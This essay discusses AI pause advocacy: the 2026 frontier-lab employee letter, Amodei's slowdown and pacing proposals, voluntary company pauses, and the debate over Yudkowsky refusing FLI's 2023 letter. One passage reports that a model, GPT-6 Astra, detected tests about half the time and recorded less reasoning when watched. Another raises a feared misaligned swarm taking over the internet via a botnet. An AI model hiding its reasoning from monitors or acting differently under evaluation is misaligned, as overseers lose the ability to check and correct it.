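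They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) described the request as one for help building tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". A defender of pausing in the 2023 debate wanted a "stop button" for much the same reason. A shutdown would presumably need some of the same tools, such as ways to check what large data centres are doing.

The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Willison later put the total at 1,324. Amodei signed, as did Jan Leike, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. One early count found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff based on LinkedIn employee numbers. The signatories included a large share of the best-known researchers.

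Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI was still placing that point in the future more than three years after FLI replied to an earlier OpenAI statement that used the phrase "at some point".

Soares was glad that the employees had spoken up and thanked the organisers, but he accused them of "softpedaling". The letter opens with the claim that AI could make the future dramatically better but isn't guaranteed to. Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he said, the authorities would close it immediately, and a statement about better commutes would impress nobody.

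He also objected to the suggestion that society might need time for "security measures" and oversight, which he thought would be useless against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. In his version, society might need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He pointed out that the words "may need" already kept the signatories from claiming too much.

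Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought that many people would not have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop". He argued that the organisers had gone about as far as they could while still attracting so many important people. Because they kept preparation separate from action, people could sign even if they didn't think a slowdown was necessary yet or had a different view of the danger.

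Good evidence supports him on this. Ball, who had attacked FLI's statement nine months earlier and had since joined OpenAI, signed. He didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to plan for one. Amodei also signed, though he had turned down the 2023 letter and still opposes a pause.

The modest wording also makes the signatures harder to interpret. Micah Carroll, a signatory at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee said he did not favour stopping and would fight to make sure people didn't pause forever. Both want a way to slow AI development, but they could easily disagree about when to use it.

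Some critics thought a pause button was the wrong thing to ask for. *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* argues for ending the industry's project of replacing human workers altogether. Its author had once made "build a pause button" the main recommendation of a book on AI, but he came to see it as inadequate and decided that its main attraction was that nobody could object to it. He objects to the goal of replacing workers, which a company could achieve with perfectly safe AI. If he is right, no amount of alignment research would justify lifting a halt.

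The letter's influence on policy is uncertain. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that letters like this are very useful because they give officials cover to act. Another reader thought the US government had little interest in sharing control of an important military technology, and recalled how little physicists' letters had achieved against nuclear weapons. In September, the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which is a small part of what the employees wanted, but there is no sign that their letter caused this.

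### Amodei's slower race

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went further than the employees and called for an immediate slowdown. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, but said this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would check that they had done so.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he had seen from the attack on Hugging Face what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

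His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

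According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote that any agreement with China must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be so limited that cheating would not be "militarily existential". Yudkowsky also wants inspections, but he fears a superintelligence more than a Chinese lead, so he would accept much more risk to get an agreement.

Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's version differs from what Amodei had asked for because a company could follow it while using its unreleased models to build stronger ones.

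The Indian Express reported in *Should frontier AI development slow down?* that David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump adviser, was among those who questioned Amodei's motives. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

### A speed limit, and how little it slows

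On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and admit evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

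He continued to call stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop it first and that AI has great benefits, and said he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this.

Yet his last principle could produce a halt, because a regulator could block a training run until safety improves. An easy standard might mean only a few weeks of paperwork, while PauseAI's standard would lead to the halt PauseAI proposes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and gave no figures himself. Because nobody has set those thresholds, his proposal could fall almost anywhere between business as usual and a long pause.

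Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that scientists don't know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. They feared that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reported. An agency that can't measure the danger could also block everything, but the companies' lobbyists would presumably make that less likely.

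The waiting period is easier to assess because it is quantified. Eli Lifland (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model of how AI speeds up AI research. He found that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved AI model, beginning in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide distributions, so the exact figures aren't very reliable.

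Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait itself, and has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic applied the 14-day wait to every model, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four. The six-week pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

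The comparison shows why the length of a pause can mislead, though it isn't quite fair, because the wait happens again with each model and the delay happens only once. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods with the models they already have. The wait keeps the newest model out of that research, which Lifland thinks will drive progress.

Olle Häggström compared the approach to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow from 90 km/h to something like 50, when "You need to stop the car!" After the November essay, he thought 50 had been too generous and revised the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

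The comparison assumes that nobody can see the edge, just as Yudkowsky claims that the thresholds are invisible. If embedded evaluators can give some warning, driving more slowly helps because it leaves time to brake. Their access is therefore important, and Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all the access they promised, in order to protect their intellectual property.

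Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. He expects making the risk very small to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

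Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he'd want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. This is the right question because the objection about authoritarian states would then no longer apply. To oppose such a pause, Amodei would have to rely on the benefits of AI and on his belief that people can build it safely, and Yudkowsky's whole argument is against that belief.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic will support the laws its chief executive describes. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, an industry draft from October, included none of the essay's sensible ideas. Amodei has promised to make such laws one of his top priorities, so whether Anthropic supports or opposes a strong bill should settle the question fairly soon.

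### Pauses that companies chose for themselves

OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI also held up its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests, because Astra was extremely good at hacking. This was expensive and something AI companies "almost never do".

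The pause ended when OpenAI decided it should. Rodriguez writes that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If release had depended on safety, as PauseAI and FLI wanted, the pause would have continued.

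Anthropic postponed pretraining from November to January and may extend the delay. Diario TI reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei presents it as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Those transfers may matter more than the six-week delay, especially if people who used to make models more capable stay in their new jobs.

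Competition makes it hard for a company to do much more than this alone. Rodriguez points out that a month's pause now puts a company about a month behind. If a rival's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies working day and night, the same pause might put the company several months behind. Pausing would then lose a company the most ground at the stage when a pause might be most useful.

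In November 2026, this led to an argument among people who mostly want a global pause. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised campaigners who concentrate on raising awareness and asking companies to stop unilaterally. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thought the two sides differed less in practice than they seemed to.

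The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving suggested a compromise in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). One company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps all capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. If other companies didn't follow, it would start again. Because resuming depends on what rivals do, the company would risk a limited amount of its lead and wouldn't have to solve alignment first.

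Irving concedes that the company would have to judge ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and that companies don't usually act on evidence like that. If a competitor stopped its largest training run but carried on with everything else, the company would have to decide whether that counted as joining the pause.

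## Was refusing better than signing?

Nate Soares ran MIRI when the letter came out and shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, but he signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed his name and job title among the letter's prominent signatories. So a person could believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still sign a letter asking for a six-month pause.

The refusal looks odd for two more reasons. FLI asked for a pause of "at least" six months, so signing committed nobody to resuming training in the autumn. Yudkowsky also wrote in TIME that the moratorium was "an improvement on the margin".

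### Why did Soares sign?

Soares seems to have given no public reasons for signing the 2023 letter, but his general views make the decision easy to understand. According to a summary that circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum, if he were magically in charge, he would pause all work on making AI more capable until people had a plan that would probably succeed. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others to stop that work, or at least stop publishing it, and he thought any one of them could do some good by stopping alone.

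Someone who thinks a halt by one company would help has little reason to reject even a short halt by all of them. This is only a guess at Yudkowsky's reasoning. When he signed FLI's 2025 statement, he said he didn't want small differences to keep him away. He may have felt the same in 2023, but the difference between a halt of six months and one of several decades is large.

### What was in the text

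FLI's wording supports the "at least" objection quite well. FLI wrote that society had "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and its footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples. Nobody thinks the halt on human cloning was meant to last only six months, so a signatory could fairly say that the letter left room for a very long stop.

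Yudkowsky worried about what the public would take from the letter, which asked for a pause of "at least" six months. A signatory who wanted a longer pause could point to the words "at least" if accused of inconsistency, but someone who heard only "six months" on the news could still think six months was enough.

The words also don't address his other complaint, that the letter understated the danger. The letter lists propaganda and lost jobs first and loss of control of civilisation last. It ends with the prospect of a long "AI summer" in which everyone enjoys the rewards of existing systems. It would be odd for Yudkowsky to sign that when he expects his partner's child to die.

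He has kept objecting to this kind of mixture. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) quotes him telling the news site Semafor that people need different names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making sure that banks' AIs hand out loans fairly. A letter that covers both helps build a coalition but makes it harder to tell what the coalition fears.

### What signing could achieve

The letter could be worth signing even if nobody expected a pause. In the LessWrong discussion *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, one reader said the benefit would be a headline about industry leaders agreeing. Another pointed out that Bloomberg had already run one. BBC Radio 4 led its six o'clock news with the letter. A third reader still thought the wording could be much better, but saw no point in taking it literally. This reader saw the letter as an attempt to show that a range of people wanted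 slower progress, and thought it did an okay job of that.

On this view, signing the letter is like voting for a party. Nobody agrees with every line of a party's manifesto, and a voter who waits for a perfect one never votes. Another supporter argued that scientists, lobbyists, politicians and journalists could cite the letter to justify working on the risks.

The letter had a small early effect. FLI reported in its FAQ that UNESCO had used it to press member states for faster progress on UNESCO's AI ethics principles. Those principles are a long way from anything that would stop a superintelligence, and FLI had every reason to advertise the effect.

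Holly Elmore, who led the first American PauseAI protest in 2023 and founded PauseAI US, made a simpler argument in an interview with Shapira. She said that a pause should come before any other step because "you don't make the problem worse before you figure out your plan". She doesn't think a pause commits anyone to a particular solution. If she's right, the lack of a plan for month seven was no objection to the letter, because having no plan is the reason to pause.

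Signing also didn't prevent people from asking for more later. Within two months of the letter, Stuart Russell was telling researchers who had no solution to the control problem to stop. Olle Häggström, whose name is also on FLI's list, was telling Amodei to stop by 2026. FLI itself went from asking for a six-month pause to asking for a prohibition with no end date. The small request doesn't seem to have fixed the signatories' own expectations at six months, though Yudkowsky might have worried that it would fix everyone's.

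### What refusing could protect

One LessWrong reader argued that you can support a policy "without putting your name to a flawed argument" for it, and that insisting on good arguments is itself a way of helping. Yudkowsky more or less did this. He praised the people who signed, said their moratorium was better than nothing, and didn't ask anyone to withdraw their signatures.

Another argument for refusing is about bargaining. If the most frightened expert in the field asks for a six-month pause, that becomes the most extreme position, and a politician looking for a compromise will settle for less than six months. After the TIME essay, FLI's request was no longer the most extreme one in the debate.

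Others in the LessWrong discussion worried about crying wolf. One wrote that if campaigners raised the alarm in 2023 and nothing terrible happened for five years, people would call it hysteria, and nobody would listen when the dangerous systems arrived. This is a reason not to sign the letter, but it is a stronger reason not to announce in a national magazine that everyone is going to die.

One researcher who declined to sign had a different reason. He thought that progress toward dangerous AI was limited more by research than by scale, and that a ban on larger training runs would push people to find cleverer methods. The letter would then speed up the work he most wanted to slow. He saw some value in practising for a later pause and in sending a message, and he didn't judge those who signed. If he was right, the moratorium wasn't an improvement. Yudkowsky didn't make this claim, so he can't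 use this defence.

For Yudkowsky, the choice depended on how much better a shutdown is than a pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a six-month pause would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point and a lasting worldwide shutdown would cut it by 50. Signing is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a pause more than 50 times as much as it lowers the chance of a shutdown. If a pause would cut the risk by ten points instead, the required ratio falls from 50 to 5.

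Someone who thinks partial measures are nearly worthless should be very wary of anything that might weaken support for a shutdown, and Yudkowsky thought something close to that. But this is a reason to refuse only if signing would have made a shutdown less likely, and nobody has good evidence that it would have. If signing did no harm, even the small value of a pause was reason enough to sign.

### Signing and writing the essay

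Yudkowsky could have signed the letter and still criticized it. His TIME essay could coherently have opened with "I signed this because it is better than nothing, and here is why it is nowhere near enough," and readers would have learned the same things about extinction, the thirty years and the GPU clusters.

This would have had some drawbacks. An opponent could have asked Yudkowsky why he had signed a letter he considered hopeless, and he would have spent time explaining the words "at least". The refusal also made the essay more newsworthy. TIME wanted something topical, and an expert who rejected the famous letter as too weak was probably a better story than one more signatory with reservations.

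Even so, signing as well would probably have done him little harm. It would also have achieved little, since FLI already had thousands of names, including Soares's. His essay mattered more than his signature, and he could have published it either way. It is hard to tell from the evidence whether refusing was better than signing, because nearly everything people have observed since then is a reaction to the essay.

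### The statements that came later

Two later statements might show whether Yudkowsky has a rule about signing. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

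It isn't clear that he signed either of them. He is missing from the usual short lists of famous names, but those lists are selected from hundreds of signatories in one case and tens of thousands in the other, so his absence doesn't mean he refused.

Yudkowsky could have signed both the extinction statement and the 2025 statement without contradicting the objections he gave in TIME in 2023, and he would have needed a new reason to refuse either. The extinction statement names the danger he cares about and proposes no remedy, so it can't mislead anyone into thinking a six-month pause is enough. The 2025 statement does propose a remedy, but one that lasts until there is scientific consensus and public support, rather than until a set date.

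According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the 2023 sentence was meant to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas FLI's first letter called for a particular action. A consensus statement has to be easy to sign. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum discussion from the time, someone who had signed the pause letter commented that it "genuinely helped the discourse", but preferred the new statement in some ways. In this person's view, it was short enough for a broad coalition to join and for the debate to stay on the subject, and having fewer names made it easier to check who had really signed.

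A statement that is easy to sign reveals less about what its signatories believe. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a forum post, divides people who worry about AI into those who want their own side to build superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and those who don't want anyone to race towards it. People from both groups signed the extinction statement, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The post welcomes the 2025 statement because it separates the two groups.

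Yudkowsky's refusal in 2023 was an early attempt at this kind of separation, but an awkward one. It separated him from Soares, who agreed with him about almost everything but had signed alongside people who were mainly worried about jobs. The heads of the AI companies, whom Yudkowsky most wanted to stop, hadn't signed the letter either.

### The first reactions

Within days of the essay's publication, a reporter brought it up at a White House press briefing. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people working out how to do the most good, said the clip of the exchange could have come from *Don't Look Up*, a film in which the authorities don't take a comet warning seriously.

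Two months later, Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, responded much more respectfully to a question about the extinction statement. She called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that its risks had to be dealt with first. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

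Nobody can now separate the effect of the May statement's calm wording from the other causes of its success. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also backed it, and officials had had two more months to see ChatGPT in use. The pause letter and the essay may even have made people more receptive to it. Its success therefore doesn't show that calm sentences work better than talk of dead children.

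Members of the forum disagreed sharply about the essay. One feared that the plan wouldn't work and that people worried about alignment would lose credibility with sympathizers who still wanted to use AI to improve the world. After noticing that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter, the same person began to see a path to "tons of more investment in alignment". The early evidence was generally about this weak.

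As a small test, another forum member sent the essay to four friends who didn't work on AI. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but trusted that the experts knew more and thought it made sense to slow down drastically. Another already found such powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving technology alarming and wanted safeguards, but called the essay overwrought and thought the argument had missing links. The member acknowledged that four clever friends don't represent the public. Still, these two came away wanting roughly what FLI wanted, despite reading Yudkowsky's argument that FLI's request was far too small.

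Much of the anger was about the airstrikes. A member who put the chance of doom below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level of risk. Another argued that someone whose estimate is far higher than other experts' should be cautious about extreme measures, because the others may be right. He granted that recommending a policy to governments is much less dangerous than acting alone, since governments will listen to other experts too.

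None of this harm came from refusing to sign. Yudkowsky could have refused, explained why six months wasn't enough, and left the discussion of airstrikes for a longer piece. Signing FLI's letter wouldn't have softened the airstrikes passage either.

A more useful comment on the forum described two strategies. People could stay on good terms with the AI companies and speed up alignment research, or they could get governments to slow everybody down, even if that made the companies furious. The essay was bad for the first strategy but possibly good for the second, because companies have to comply with governments even when they're offended. Yudkowsky had given up on the first strategy long before, but the essay was a real loss for anyone who hadn't.

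### What the polls can't show

People often cite polls in this argument. Most Americans now say they want slower AI development, and a campaigner could credit the letter, the essay, or neither for that.

The wording of FLI's poll also matters. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about FLI's second statement, reproduces the poll's findings. The 5% who supported the status quo were supporting "fast, unregulated development", which isn't how its defenders would describe it. The 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe.

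That condition is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to a six-month timetable, and it suggests he was wrong if he feared that the public would only ever accept a small request. But the question was about a technology that doesn't exist yet. To find out whether the letter or the essay changed anybody's mind, a pollster would have needed to question the same people before and after they read it.

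### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Several people on the forum hoped the essay would make FLI look reasonable. One wrote that the little evidence available suggests extreme talk makes a cause more visible and increases support for its moderates. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran the best-known experiments on it, two online studies with 2,772 participants in total, one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement. They kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied what participants learned about a more radical group in the same movement. Support for the moderates rose when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison, so participants identified with them more.

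On these results, Yudkowsky shouldn't have expected to help FLI very much. The researchers separated radical tactics from radical aims and found that the tactics drove the effect. Yudkowsky's aim was extremely radical, but his tactic, a magazine essay, was one of the mildest there is. Although the airstrikes he proposed would be violent, he was proposing them as a policy for governments, not describing something his movement was doing.

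The experiments also measured opinions right after people had read about groups on a screen. They didn't test what happens over three years, or when the radical and the moderates publicly disagree about whether the moderates' request is worth signing. So this research doesn't justify the refusal, but it also gives no reason to think that Yudkowsky hurt FLI.

### Mowshowitz's second thoughts

Zvi Mowshowitz didn't sign the letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but his quick reaction in 2023 was that he was happy it existed. His post *On the FLI Open Letter* described a wide range of responses, including from people who feared the letter would do harm and people who thought it would do nothing.

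By October 2025, Yudkowsky had decided that he had been wrong to welcome the pause letter at first, for two reasons. He thought it had weakened the effect of a better document, the extinction statement. Opponents had also used the letter for years against people who suggested that future AI might be dangerous. They could answer that such a person must have wanted to halt everything in 2023 and must still want to, which usually wasn't true.

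The second reason is convincing, though limited, because he has experienced this himself. The first is much harder to check. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. It's hard to say how the statement would have done better without the letter, and it might have done worse if nobody had been talking about the subject.

If Mowshowitz is right, it was good not to sign, but for nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's reason. Mowshowitz thinks FLI gave opponents an easy target by asking for a specific halt too soon, while Yudkowsky thought FLI had asked for far too little. By Mowshowitz's standard, Yudkowsky's TIME essay did more harm than signing could have, because an indefinite halt backed by airstrikes is an even easier target.

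He and Soares can both cite later events, though. Mowshowitz himself signed the 2025 statement, which asks for much more than the 2023 letter did. But the statement concerns only superintelligence, so people who warn about AI don't have to defend stopping today's products.

### Alexander and Mowshowitz in 2026

The argument about asking for everything resumed in November 2026, when Scott Alexander coined "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for a position he opposes. As he describes them, its supporters think that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if its rivals carry on, that employees who take it seriously should quit even if they work on alignment, and that a country that does should restrict AI even if China keeps racing.

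Alexander also wants a global pause, and calls working for one Plan A. He calls everything else Plan C, in which companies keep building and try to make their systems safe as they go. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Alexander thinks Plan A is best but probably won't happen, so a large share of humanity's chance of survival comes from Plan C. Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment, so telling those people to leave damages it.

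Mowshowitz accepts part of this. He agrees that Plan A is best but probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes come through Plan C. He considers this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that the world as a whole should work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C, though he isn't sure this holds for each person or group. But he says it's obvious that employees who resign and raise the alarm do some good, and that the two sides should be arguing about how much. He also denies any consensus for SURA, writing that even a weak version is a minority view and the full version is rare.

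Their underlying disagreement is about how good the fallback is. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C more than a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz isn't sure, but he sees several ways to reach a 90% chance of doom. The companies might carry out a workable method badly, or they might solve alignment but have no sensible plan for the resulting AIs.

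The same disagreement separated Yudkowsky from the letter's supporters. Someone who sees a decent chance of muddling through has far more reason to value partial measures and good relations with the people who would carry them out. Alexander finds Yudkowsky's kind of pessimism hard to understand. Mowshowitz calls it "super reasonable", though he isn't fully convinced.

In other ways the 2026 argument has little to do with 2023. FLI wanted all the key laboratories to stop together, and Yudkowsky wanted the whole world to stop, so neither was asking one company to stop alone. Alexander's fear that the most careful people will leave the laboratories is serious, but nobody had to leave a job to sign the letter, so that fear can't be a reason for or against Yudkowsky's signature.

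It fits Soares a little better, because he thinks one company could do good by stopping alone. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, similarly suggests, with "very low confidence", that a national moratorium might help even with weak enforcement and no sign of an international agreement, because other governments would see how seriously that country took the threat. The same reasoning would apply to the 2023 letter if the laboratories had actually paused, but it is much less relevant to the value of a list of signatures.

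### Is Yudkowsky driving people away?

Elmore has a different complaint. She told Shapira that Yudkowsky does things "specifically to alienate and damage the reputation of the cause", and that this makes her own public work harder. Her examples include a photograph he posed for, which felt to her like a betrayal.

Elmore also objects to MIRI's former plan, which she describes as having a small team build a powerful AI and use it for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that would change the world's course. She calls that a coup and says Yudkowsky has never asked himself whether it was acceptable. Shapira thinks Yudkowsky would have brought in more people as the project progressed, but Elmore saw no sign of this. Shapira also thinks critics ask too much of the man who laid the movement's foundations.

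Very little of this is about the letter. She isn't complaining that he asks for too much, since PauseAI US belongs to a movement that wants a halt for as long as safety takes. But it bears on his refusal to sign, because a political movement needs people who will stand alongside others they find irritating, as Soares has now done twice. In 2023 Yudkowsky chose instead to say, politely, that the others were asking for too little, and someone who already found him arrogant would see that as more arrogance.

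Nobody knows whether Yudkowsky has lost the movement allies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. That is a tiny turnout for a cause that most Americans say they sympathise with, but it could have many explanations, including that most people don't go to protests.

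Congress did eventually become more interested, but apparently because of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. About four days later, PauseAI US brought constituents to Washington to meet their representatives, and Elmore found that people in the offices suddenly wanted details. Coxon was repeating what Yudkowsky had said in his TIME essay, and Elmore thinks the worry had been building until one more warning made it boil over. If so, the essay and the letter might both deserve some of the credit.

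Shapira noticed the same change in his calls to congressional staff. A few weeks earlier, one office had told him, "Listen, we're not doing the treaty, okay?" After Coxon's resignation, staff wanted to know how much the US should give its AI Safety Institute. FLI's list in 2023 had included public money for safety research.
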